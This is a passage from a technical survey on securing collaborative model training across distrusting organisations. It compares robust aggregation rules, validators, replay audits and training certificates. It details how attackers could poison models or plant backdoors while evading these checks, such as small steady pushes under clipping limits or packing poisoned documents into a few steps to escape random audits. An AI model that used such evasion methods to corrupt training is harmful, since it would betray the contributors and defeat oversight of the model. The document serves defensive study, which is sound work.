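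Some misconduct, such as refusing to send data and blaming the network, leaves no proof. For these cases, any contributor can have another removed by agreeing to leave as well. An attacker can abuse this rule, but it loses one of its own identities for each honest contributor it removes. If seven of 16 contributors are malicious, one such removal leaves six malicious contributors out of 14, a slightly smaller share.

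Gorbunov and colleagues tested that number of attackers on CIFAR-10. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then cheated at every step until they were banned, which usually took no more than 150 steps. With strong limits on outliers and two validators, which took up an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its accuracy after every attack they tried. One validator was enough for all but one of the attacks. Without any attack, the strong limits lowered final accuracy by 0.6%. A language model, ALBERT-large, also recovered when they trained it on 16 machines with seven attackers.

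These attackers were easy to catch because they cheated continually. By a rough calculation, one that cheated in a single step would escape detection more than nine times in ten, although the limits on outliers would restrict the damage. The guarantees also require that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. A gradient computed correctly from poisoned public data will still pass every check.

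The twenty organisations cannot adopt the protocol as it stands, because recomputing a hospital's gradient requires its patients' records. They could still follow the protocol's order of events by all committing to their work before randomly choosing whose to check.

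## Testing updates before they enter the model

A log can prove that an organisation sent a particular update in round 212, but that update may still damage the model. The coordinator needs to examine the numbers in each update before averaging. It can compare an update with a fixed limit, the other nineteen updates or a reference it trusts, and it can also test the update on data.

### Five rules for limiting bad updates

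Robust aggregation changes the averaging step so that a few bad updates cannot move the model far. The simplest rule is norm clipping. The norm of an update, written ‖Δₖ‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coordinator shrinks any update longer than a limit C and leaves the others alone:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ · min( 1, C / ‖Δₖ‖ )

Clipping stops an attacker from multiplying its update by twenty, but the shrunken update still points in the direction the attacker chose. Clipping therefore works only if short updates do little harm.

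The coordinate median treats each parameter separately and uses the median of the proposed changes. The trimmed mean drops the b highest and b lowest values of each parameter before averaging:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2b)

Suppose five contributors propose changing a parameter by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 20. The plain mean is 4.88, the median is 1.1, and the trimmed mean with b = 1 is 1.2. The median and trimmed mean both assume that bad values are a minority for every parameter, and the trimmed mean also requires the coordinator to guess how many attackers there are.

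Krum compares whole updates. If at most f of the n contributors are malicious, it gives each update the score

score(k) = Σ ‖Δₖ − Δᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δₖ. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model, and Krum discards all the others. This works only if honest updates lie close together and any one of them can stand in for the rest.

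With FLTrust, the coordinator keeps a small, clean data set and trains on it in every round to produce a reference update Δ₀. Each contributor's weight depends on the angle between its update and the reference:

sₖ = max( 0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀) )

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and takes the weighted average. It does not require most contributors to be honest, but the clean data must represent what all the contributors are trying to learn.

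Krum, the median and the trimmed mean do need an honest majority, so a Sybil attacker with enough identities can defeat them.

### A patient attacker

Suppose the twenty organisations clip every update at length C and weight all contributors equally. A single attacker can then move the model by at most C/20 per round. If it pushes in the same direction every time, the total over the run is

500 × C/20 = 25C

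For comparison, if nineteen honest updates of length C pointed in random directions, they would move the model by about √19 × C/20, or 0.22C, per round. These moves would mostly cancel, leaving the model about 4.9C from its starting point after 500 rounds. Real honest updates partly agree, so they move the model further, but this shared movement does not undo a steady push in a different direction.

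The figure of 25C is an upper limit. If the push makes the model worse on ordinary data, honest training will counteract it. Honest training counteracts a backdoor less because honest contributors probably have no examples that contain the trigger. Lowering C would reduce how far the attacker can push the model, but it would also slow honest training.

More sophisticated rules have a similar weakness. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, describe a class of rules with the guarantee

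‖aggregate − honest mean‖ ≤ β √v

Here v is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction, and β is of the order of √ε, where ε is the fraction of contributors who are malicious. If one organisation in twenty is malicious, √ε is about 0.22. Greater differences between the honest organisations increase v and give the attacker more room.

Most of these rules also don't achieve their guarantee on language models, because calculating v over all the parameters takes too much computation. An exception is RandEigen, which filters updates using random low-dimensional projections. Huang and colleagues still got a watermark past it by keeping each update close to the honest ones and pushing consistently over many rounds. Contributors could use the watermark to show that someone had trained a model on their data. A backdoor could plausibly get through in the same way.

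### What happens when honest contributors differ

In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) compared several rules on a small model that classifies images of colon tissue. Four of the 20 simulated contributors were malicious, and the classes were unevenly spread among contributors. The table gives the model's accuracy. A sign-flip attacker sends the exact opposite of its honest update, while the attack called "a little is enough" keeps its values within the normal range. PoCQ is the researchers' own system.

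| Rule | No attack | Sign flip | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.6% | 67.9% | 77.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.9% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Coordinate median | 76.2% | 68.2% | 75.1% |
| Krum | 45.5% | 42.5% | 55.3% |
| PoCQ | 77.6% | 77.2% | 76.7% |

Krum lowered accuracy by 32 points when nobody was attacking, because no single contributor had representative data. The median and trimmed mean did about as well as plain averaging against sign-flipping, even though the trimmed mean was set up with the true number of attackers. The more subtle attack did so little damage that accuracy was lower with any of the defences than without one. Abed and colleagues tested only attacks that cause general damage, so the table provides no evidence about backdoors.

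Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) tested targeted data poisoning in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*. Ten simulated water plants, three of them malicious, trained a shared model to detect intrusions. The malicious plants added recorded or invented attack data to their training sets as examples of normal operation, so that the model would learn to ignore those attacks. The next table covers four versions of this poisoning. The last column gives the drop, in percentage points, in the share of the targeted attacks that the model detects.

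| Rule | Malicious updates admitted | Detection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Coordinate median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |
| FLTrust | 8 to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |

These losses are large given that even an honestly trained model detected only about 20% of the targeted attack periods. Yet with plain averaging, the model's overall score did not fall. Krum excluded every malicious update but still lost 9.2 points, because it used only one plant's update per round.

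FLTrust also did well against attackers who trained on honest data and then tampered with the update, losing at most 1.5 points. Plain averaging lost 7.1 points to sign-flipping and 8.8 to scaled updates. These comparisons used only three random starts, and the setting favoured FLTrust because all ten "plants" were different periods in one real plant's records, and the coordinator's clean data came from the same records. Twenty hospitals would differ more from one another and might be unable to give the coordinator any records.

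If the twenty organisations cannot agree on a reference data set, clipping is their safest default. It keeps at least part of every update, including unusual-looking ones from a children's hospital. Setting the limit C to the median update length in each round avoids having to guess it in advance.

### Covenant-72B and its validator

A coordinator that has suitable data can measure directly whether an update helps. The largest test of this approach is Covenant-72B, the open language-model run whose report appeared in March 2026. Anyone could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, although the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The validator software, called Gauntlet, works as follows:

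1. It runs quick checks on every submission, for example whether the contributor is working from the current model.
2. It applies some of the submitted updates to the model, one at a time, and measures the loss on small batches before and after.
3. It does this both for data assigned to that contributor and for other data.
4. It uses the results to update a long-term ranking of contributors, then combines the ranking with the quick checks to select up to 20 submissions.
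5. It rescales the selected updates relative to their median length, and the contributors average them.

The gain from update Δₖ on a batch B is

gain = L(wₜ; B) − L(wₜ + Δₖ; B)

An honest contributor's update should improve the model most on the data the contributor was assigned. If it improves the model more on other data, the contributor receives a negative score. This is meant to catch copying, since a copied update reflects someone else's assignment. The test works less well when two contributors' assignments overlap, which the design allows.

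The run trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the finished model scored 75.9% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 80.4%.

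The group trained a competitive model despite open entry, but these results don't show how well Gauntlet resists attack. Lidin and colleagues measured participation, speed and benchmark scores but report no trial with known attackers, so the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. The model's good scores could mean that the validator stopped serious attacks or that nobody attempted one.

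On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs selected. Some of the other updates failed checks or looked poor, but the organisers also deliberately kept more contributors active than they needed so that they could replace any who left. The 7.5 unselected updates per round were therefore not all blocked attacks.

Comparing assigned data with other data probably does not help against backdoors either, because a contributor can train on its assigned data and mix in a few poisoned examples.

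The twenty organisations could not copy Gauntlet exactly, because its validator needs samples of everyone's training data. Covenant-72B used web text that every contributor could download. Hospitals could instead score each update on their own held-out records and publish the gains. Differences between hospitals might be useful, since an update that helps nineteen and harms one deserves a closer look. But nobody else could check a score based on private records, so a hospital could lie about a competitor's update.

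### Who controls the tests

The Covenant team later accused Bittensor of being centrally controlled. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Covenant AI announced on 9 April that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades, had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, and had shut down some of their infrastructure without agreement.

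The Block quotes Steeves's posts about future plans for the network but notes that he did not address these claims. This evidence does not settle the dispute, and none of the reported accusations concerns tampering with the model. The dispute still matters for open training because contributors depend on the payments, so whoever can stop the payments can probably stop the run, even if the validator scores every update fairly.

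PoCQ reduces the need to trust a single validator by having contributors judge one another and publish the numbers behind their votes. Each round has four steps:

1. Every contributor signs and publishes a hash of its update, together with the length of each layer's part of the update.
2. Once the deadline for hashes has passed, each contributor reveals its update to four to six others. The hash of the previous blockchain entry determines who they are, so nobody can choose their own judges.
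3. Each judge compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the model's four layers are more than 2.5 times, or less than a tenth of, the median length. It also rejects an update whose cosine with the median direction is below −0.1.
4. The judge publishes a signed vote with the length ratios and the cosine.

Contributors commit to their updates before revealing them, which prevents an attacker from tailoring its update to the others in the same round. Anyone can recompute the length test because the layer lengths and the list of judges are public, but checking the cosine requires the updates themselves. A contributor whose update was rejected can demand that the judge disclose them, but this exposes other contributors' updates.

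PoCQ permanently removes a contributor only when the record contradicts it, for example if its update does not match its hash. It only suspends a contributor for an unusual update, initially for five rounds, because an honest contributor with unusual data can produce one too.

In the tests with uneven data, PoCQ kept out 93% of updates with added noise, 91% of sign-flipped updates and only about 1% of honest ones. Against three attacks designed to look normal, it kept out 7.5%, 5% and 0% of updates. Updates from the third attack, "a little is enough", agreed with the median direction better than honest updates did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 against 0.23.

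PoCQ removed every dishonest judge, even when nine of the 20 contributors voted against everyone, because each dishonest judge's vote contradicted its own published numbers. A judge that also falsified the cosine would escape until one of its victims challenged it. PoCQ caught every contributor who submitted an exact copy of another's update, but none of the four who made small changes to the copy first.

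PoCQ relies on a median, so it fails when attackers make up half of the group. Accuracy was 77.6% with eight sign-flipping attackers and 13.2% with ten. The full protocol added about 0.3 seconds to a round with 3.6 seconds of training, for a model of only 1.66 million parameters.

The rule against copying may also be open to abuse. PoCQ hashes the update without the contributor's key and treats whoever published a hash first as its owner. An attacker that saw an honest contributor's hash on its way to the blockchain could publish it first and make the real owner look like the copier. The attacker would lose its place when it failed to reveal a matching update, but the honest contributor might lose its place too. The twenty organisations can avoid this by including the key identifier in what they hash, as in the signed update record, and by judging copies only after everyone has revealed their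 updates.

### Checking the training data against physical laws

Poisoned data can produce an update that looks normal, so Nijsse and colleagues also test the data. In a water plant, a running pump should produce flow, and the level of a tank should change with the water going in and out. For each tank, their software learns a rule of the form

change in level = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + c

from records of normal operation, where the F terms are flow readings and the other values are constants. The coordinator rejects a batch if more than 1% of its rows break a rule by more than the usual measurement error.

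The check accepted all 25 honest data sets. On the main water-treatment data, it rejected every batch in which the attackers had invented readings. When attackers who knew the check's rules replayed recordings of real attacks and adjusted the readings to satisfy those rules, 38 of 60 batches passed. The adjustments also made the poisoned data less harmful. Together, the check and the adjustments removed 78% of the damage on average across five aggregation rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 97%.

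Contributors can pass the check without revealing their readings. Each commits to 1,024 rows with a Merkle root, and the coordinator then picks 32 rows at random. The contributor gives a zero-knowledge proof that at most one of those rows breaks a rule. Making the proof took 12 seconds on an Apple M3 Pro, and checking it took 0.29 seconds. The check rejected 99.8% of replayed attacks that the attackers had not adjusted, and it passed 98.5% of honest batches. At that rate, an honest contributor would miss about seven of 500 rounds.

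The proof covers the committed batch but does not establish that the update was trained on it. As Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge, a contributor can commit honest data, pass the check and then train on poisoned data. They suggest closing the gap by re-running selected rounds or by proving the whole training step, which still takes a great deal of computation.

The data root in the twenty organisations' signed records has the same weakness. The method also needs a law that all honest data obey. Some medical measurements may obey such a law, but ordinary text does not.

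### When the coordinator cannot see the updates

Clipping, comparing and scoring updates all require someone to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. According to Capano and colleagues, Google uses secure aggregation to train next-word prediction for its keyboard, and Apple uses it to learn which scenes people often photograph. The coordinator can still test the combined update and discard the whole round if the model gets worse, but it cannot tell who caused the damage.

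The organisations could compromise by summing the updates in five groups of four and forming new groups at random each round. If an attack visibly spoiled one group's sum, its four members would be suspects. After four such rounds, the chance that any honest organisation had been in the attacker's group every time would be only about 1%. However, a sum of four updates reveals more about each member's data than a sum of twenty.

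Alternatively, contributors can prove that their hidden updates are within agreed limits. In outline, each contributor would do the following:

1. Commit to every entry of its update with a type of commitment that can be added, so that combining everyone's commitments gives a commitment to the total.
2. Prove in zero knowledge that every entry is within a permitted range and that the squares of all entries add up to at most C².
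3. Send the masked update together with the proof. The coordinator rejects submissions without a valid proof and compares the final total with the combined commitments.

The range check matters because these systems calculate with numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. Without it, an attacker could submit an update with huge entries whose squares add up to a small total after wrapping around.

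Nijsse and colleagues describe two such systems, RoFL and ACORN, as proving that an update's length and largest entry are within limits. EIFFeL instead splits each update into random-looking pieces and distributes them among the contributors, who jointly check the update without reconstructing it. They can apply any public rule that can be written as a calculation, such as a minimum cosine similarity with a reference update.

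A proof of length gives the same protection as clipping and has the same weakness. An attacker can prove that each of its 500 updates has length C and still push the model by up to 25C.

The main obstacle for the twenty organisations is the size of the updates. The proof system that Nijsse and colleagues used handled about 25,000 elementary checks per second. Squaring the billion entries in one update would require at least a billion checks, which would take about 11 hours at that speed, not counting range checks. Systems designed for length proofs should be faster, but they would have to be far faster to prove 10,000 updates of this size.

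### Checking a hidden sum

A coordinator that receives only masked updates can still leave one out or change the total. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) propose using a harmless backdoor to detect this. In every round, one contributor secretly acts as the verifier. It trains its update to recognise a private trigger, a coloured patch of 2 × 2 pixels, and amplifies that part of the update so that it survives averaging. The verifier then tests the new model on images with the patch. If fewer than 70% of them produce the chosen answer, the verifier concludes that the coordinator omitted or altered its update.

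In experiments with image classifiers, the response to the trigger stayed above 70% when the coordinator was honest and fell to about 10% when it dropped the verifier's update. Later training erased the trigger from the model, and a final round of local training restored accuracy to roughly the level of plain averaging.

If the coordinator drops a fraction ρ of contributors in each of k rounds, and every round has a new random verifier, the probability of detection is

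1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

For one organisation in twenty, this gives a 5% chance in a single round and about 90% after 45 rounds. Qin and colleagues instead use a secret rotation in which each contributor verifies once every n rounds, so an organisation that the coordinator always dropped would notice within 20 rounds. The same rotation repeats throughout the run, so a coordinator that found out who had verified in the first 20 rounds would know when it could drop each organisation without being detected. The verifier also has to announce its result every round, which reveals whose turn it is unless the announcement is anonymous.

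The method is very cheap. Qin and colleagues compared the extra time per round with two cryptographic schemes, LightVeriFL and a two-server protocol:

| Model | Backdoor method | LightVeriFL | Two-server protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.39 s | 39 s | 274 s |
| MobileNet-V1 | 0.67 s | 517 s | 1,801 s |
| ResNet-18 | 1.03 s | 1,934 s | did not finish |

ResNet-18 has only about 11 million parameters. If LightVeriFL's time grew in proportion to model size, checking one round of the twenty organisations' model would take about two days.

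The backdoor method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. It tests whether the verifier's update had an effect, so it would probably miss a coordinator that included every update and added a poisoned one of its own. It also conflicts with other defences. Qin and colleagues amplify the trigger tenfold, and a strict length limit could shrink it until the check failed. A malicious contributor could claim that a real backdoor was a verification signal, unless everyone had committed to their triggers beforehand.

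*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that tests hidden updates and verifies the result. Several servers can apply rules such as norm clipping, trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust to encrypted updates, and the guarantees require only one server to be honest. This would suit the twenty organisations, which could have competitors run the servers. The paper reports that the system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also split trust between servers. Those ratios do not show how much slower it is than ordinary averaging, which the organisations would need to know before using it on updates of a billion parameters.

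## Checking a training claim by replaying part of it

An update can have a normal length, agree with the other nineteen and lower the loss, even if it came from ten local steps instead of fifty or from data the organisation never declared. Tests on the update can't detect this, because they measure its effect on the model rather than how the organisation produced it. A replay audit repeats part of the training and compares the result with the record.

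### How a replay audit works

For one of the twenty organisations, an audit would have these steps:

1. Before training, the organisation commits to its data and agrees with the others on the code, the settings and the rule that assigns examples to steps.
2. During training, it saves the state of the model at regular points, along with the examples in each batch and any random numbers the code used.
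3. It signs a hash of this record and adds it to the append-only log.
4. A random draw then selects the steps to check.
5. An auditor loads the state saved just before a selected step, runs the step on the recorded batch and compares the result with the next saved state.

An organisation that knew the draw in advance could do the selected steps honestly and cheat on the others. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, therefore requires the company doing the training to commit to its final parameters and all its evidence before anyone reveals the random numbers. The organisation should not control the draw either. If a hash of its own record determined the selection, it could keep changing the record slightly until the draw missed its false steps. The twenty organisations could instead generate the random number jointly, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues.

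Saving the state after every step would take too much space. Adam, a common training method, keeps two extra numbers for each parameter, so a full state of the 1-billion-parameter model takes 12 GB at four bytes per number. Saving 500,000 of these would take 6 PB. Replaying whole updates takes much less storage, because the log already fixes the base model and the signed update at the end of the 50 steps. The auditor then needs only the batches and Adam's extra numbers from the start of the round, or just the batches if the organisations reset Adam every round.

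Replaying 1% of the updates means repeating 100 of them, or 5,000 local steps. If each update took 20 minutes to compute, as a round did in the Covenant run, the audit would take about 33 hours on one contributor's hardware.

Replay exposes undeclared changes, such as extra examples, skipped steps or an update multiplied by twenty. It does not detect poisoned data that an organisation has declared, because replaying the training on that data produces the same update.

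### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the auditor checks each step independently with probability p, and a replay always recognises a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Chance of detection at a 1% checking rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
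| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 250 | 91.9% |
| 459 | 99.0% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for k, which gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or 458.2.

The formula does not include the length of the run. A free-rider that skips all 25,000 of its steps is practically certain to be caught, but an attacker that needs only a few false steps will probably escape. The example run uses 20 billion tokens over 500,000 steps, or 40,000 tokens per step. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, so an organisation could include them in 11 steps without declaring them and face a 10.5% chance of detection. Putting one document in each of 250 steps would raise that chance to 91.9%.

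The chance of detection also depends on whether the auditor replays whole updates or separate steps. If the auditor replays whole updates, 11 false steps in the same round count as one false update, and the chance falls to 1%. Checking 5,000 separate steps takes the same amount of computing and keeps the chance at 10.5%, but it requires saved states from within the rounds.

An attacker that renews its backdoor in 20 rounds is easier to catch than one that attacks in a single round. To have a 99% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to replay 20.6% of the updates, found by solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.01 for the fraction replayed, p. The same chance of catching a single-round attack would require replaying 99% of the updates.

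### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay to settle who had trained a model, for example after a theft, and to check the work of untrusted machines in distributed training. The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals and records the batches, hashes of the data and the settings. It encrypts this record for the verifier, then signs and publishes it.

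In each pass through the data, the verifier replays the intervals in which the parameters changed most, rather than random ones, because a forger's shortcuts tend to cause larger changes than honest training does. It accepts an interval if the replayed parameters are within a distance δ of the recorded ones, which allows for differences between machines.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model, because the forger would have to run gradient descent backwards. Later researchers found that a forger can do less work by choosing a convenient starting point, designing data that move the model in the desired direction, or hiding discrepancies within the tolerance δ.

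If auditors check only the largest changes, an attacker can also avoid scrutiny by keeping its own changes small. Recorded signals of this kind are still useful, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how to use them to select intervals of outsourced fine-tuning. The twenty organisations could spend part of their auditing budget on suspicious updates, but they should choose most of the replays at random, since an attacker cannot predict a random selection.

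### Testing whether the model remembers its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make such records harder to forge. A hash of the whole data set and a short random number determine both the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so a forger cannot design examples for a particular point in training. The twenty organisations could do the same in every round by deriving the order of the batches from the data root and the hash of the base model.

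They also found a check that is much cheaper than replay. For an example d and model parameters w, they define

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

This value jumps just after the model trains on d, then gradually fades. An auditor can therefore test whether each saved state shows fresh memorisation of the batches that supposedly led to it. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training.

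The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000 steps. The test detected invented intermediate states, two training runs joined together, and batches that the trainer had claimed but skipped. It failed when the trainer added undeclared examples, because the auditor cannot test memorisation of text it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment of the training, memorisation of the declared text looked normal. But the parameters changed more than usual in that segment, and replaying it revealed the addition.

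The paper acknowledges that both methods would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, and that the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Replaying 1,000 steps to check one segment also takes a lot of computation, though far less than repeating the entire run.

### Why the same step gives different numbers

Replay is complicated because two computers often get different results from the same step. This happens because the order in which numbers are added affects rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

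Graphics processors divide large sums among thousands of parallel threads. Processor types differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they split the work and combine the parts in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that fixing the software version and random seed did not remove the differences in training results between three types of Nvidia processor. The trained models can be equally accurate overall but disagree on individual predictions.

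A tolerance is the easiest remedy. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and recorded parameters, then divide it by the average distance that the two training segments moved the model:

error = ‖replayed − recorded‖ / ½ (‖replayed − start‖ + ‖recorded − start‖)

The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a limit that honest replays almost always meet. A looser limit causes fewer false accusations but lets a cheater deviate further without being caught. *OVIG* states that it aims to catch only deviations whose gradients differ by more than a calibrated limit.

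A cheater can exploit the error tolerance again in every check. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* for interactive proofs, in which a prover answers a series of random questions about a calculation. They set the error limits backwards from the final check so that a large error in the result cannot shrink unnoticed along the way. This is a theoretical result, and applying it to a training run would take further work.

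For the twenty organisations, an allowed difference per update has the same weakness as a clipping limit, because a patient attacker could use the full allowance in every round without failing a replay.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences by calculating with eight-byte numbers and rounding the intermediate results to four bytes. Rounding usually discards the digits in which the machines differ. Occasionally, two machines get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, like 2.4999 and 2.5001 when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each value near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

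With this method, the three types of processor produced identical parameters for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The method relies on the discrepancies staying within the extra digits and requires storing the rounding choices.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) instead use their own library, RepOps, to add up the terms of each sum in the same order on every machine. RepOps still runs independent parts of a calculation in parallel. Arun and colleagues work at Gensyn, a company that trains models on other people's computers.

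| Remedy | How the auditor compares results | Reported training time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Distance below a limit | No change to training | Small deviations pass |
| Recorded rounding | Exact match | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal for GPT-2 | Large log of rounding choices |
| Reproducible operators | Exact match | 1.67 times normal for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100, and 4.74 times on the smaller T4 | Four-byte numbers and one processor only |

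Arun and colleagues put the rounding log at 18 MB per training step, which would come to 9 TB for the example run. They say this figure is for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues report tests on the 117-million-parameter version. If the 18 MB figure is for the smaller model and the log grows in proportion to model size, the log for the example run would take up about 77 TB, nearly four times as much as the updates.

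RepOps does not yet cover training on several processors at once. *OPEN-1B* (2026) shows how an auditor could replay a step of such training on a single processor. The auditor calculates in turn the gradient that each original processor would have produced, and adds the gradients in the order the original machines combined them. This takes longer but doesn't require a copy of the trainer's cluster.

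### Settling a dispute with a referee

When an auditor's result differs from the record, the organisation may reply that the auditor made the mistake. Verde settles such disputes without having anyone else repeat the whole calculation. It has two or more trainers run the same program, and a referee with much less computing power steps in if their final results differ:

1. Both trainers send the referee hashes of their saved states, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
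2. The trainers rerun the interval just before that point and save states more often. They repeat this until they have found the first training step on which they disagree.
3. Both send hashes for every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. The referee checks whether both used the correct operation and inputs. If they did, it recomputes that operation and rejects the trainer whose output is wrong.

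If the trainers save N states at each level, they rerun a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + … of the training, which sums to 1/(N − 1), or 5.3% with 20 states. Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search that halves the disputed part of the training each time, so finding one step among 500,000 would take 19 comparisons.

Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers submit the same false result, nobody disputes it and the referee accepts it. Having every step done twice also takes up half the machines. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives the example of a run with 320 machines, in which 160 would only duplicate the work of the others.

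The twenty organisations don't need to duplicate every update, because an auditor that replays a randomly selected one can act as the second trainer. The auditor and the organisation would call the referee only if their results differ. Having a referee protects an honest organisation from a careless or hostile auditor. The referee would see the inputs of only one operation, but a hospital's inputs might still reveal something about a patient.

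### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer's own computer do the replays while training is still under way. It produces a certificate that others can check without repeating the training. The certificate begins with a hash of the starting state, a hash of the training code and measurements of the software that is running. It then adds one record per training step:

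1. The software records a sketch, or short summary, of the parameters, a hash of the optimiser's state (for Adam, its extra numbers) and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records a new sketch and a new state hash.
3. It calculates a pseudorandom number from these values, a one-time value and secret material. In 1% of cases, the number selects the step for replay.
4. For a selected step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared code again and compares the new sketch and the optimiser's state with the record. It also compares one parameter chosen at random.
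5. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

Because each key signs only one record, someone who steals the current key cannot use it to rewrite earlier records. The same machine runs the step both times, so differences between types of processor don't affect the comparison.

The sketch is what makes it possible to commit to the parameters at every step. For a matrix of parameters θ, the software calculates

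r = θQ

where Q is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than rows, and stores a hash of r. Suppose someone changes a row of θ by δ. The sketch misses the change only if δQ = 0. If Q has l columns, this almost always requires changing at least l + 1 numbers in that row, so an attacker cannot hide a change to just a few. Anyone with the finished model can calculate its sketch and check whether the model belongs to the certificate.

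The batch hashes let a reader check whether a passage was in the training data. The software hashes every overlapping passage of a set length, so a reader can hash a sentence from a benchmark, for example, and look for it in the certificate. A match shows that the sentence was in the data. If there is no match, that exact wording was absent, but the data could still contain a paraphrase, because changing one word may be enough to avoid a match. The system also measures the size of the training code to stop a trainer from hiding data there instead.

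Training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100 processors took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it, and used at most 1.11 times as much processor memory. The overhead is low partly because the software copies the optimiser's state to ordinary memory while the processors are busy communicating. In a short test with a 100-million-parameter model, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

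Liu and Sharma also added, removed and replaced training sequences. By replaying 1% of the steps, the system detected nearly every attack large enough to be effective poisoning by the standards of earlier research, and the detection rates closely matched their theoretical predictions. In a separate test, they tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model so that it answered chosen inputs differently, otherwise behaved as before and kept the same sketch. They could not achieve all three at once.

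### Three assumptions behind the certificate

The system assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the software that issues the certificate, even though the trainer controls the computer it runs on. Obfuscation hides the software's signing keys by making its code hard to read or modify. If the trainer extracted the keys, it could sign a certificate for training that never took place.

Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate that would pass as valid, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They say they did not commission a full professional security audit. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the scheme would resist an organisation with a lot to gain and months to try. Their proof allows for a stronger version in which a zero-knowledge system verifies the software, but the overheads they report are for the obfuscated version.

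The detection results also depend on attacks being spread evenly over the training steps. An attacker would prefer to concentrate the false data in a few steps. If all 250 poisoned documents went into 11 steps of the example run, replaying 1% of the steps would miss them about nine times in ten, however well the sketch worked.

The paper's proof gives a weaker guarantee than the detection formula. If an attacker finds a change that leaves the sketch the same, only the check of one randomly chosen parameter can reveal it. The chance of catching a false step is then p multiplied by the share of parameters that the attacker changed. For example, if Q has 20 columns and the attacker changes 21 of a billion parameters, the chance at a 1% checking rate is about two in ten billion. Such a small change might do no harm, and if the attacker changed every parameter, the chance would be 1%. The proof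 also assumes exact arithmetic and leaves the effect of rounding to the experiments.

Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater could not repeat the training until no false step was selected for checking, because this would take 100 full runs on average. That figure is right for a run with about 459 false steps, but a run with only ten escapes detection nine times in ten. The real protection is their rule that every attempt needs a new registered one-time value and that abandoning an attempt counts as failure. Someone outside the trainer's control has to enforce that rule.

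The system certifies a single trainer. Its tests used several processors, but all were part of one run under the same control. It does not cover a coordinator that combines updates from organisations that distrust each other.

### Replaying the work of twenty organisations

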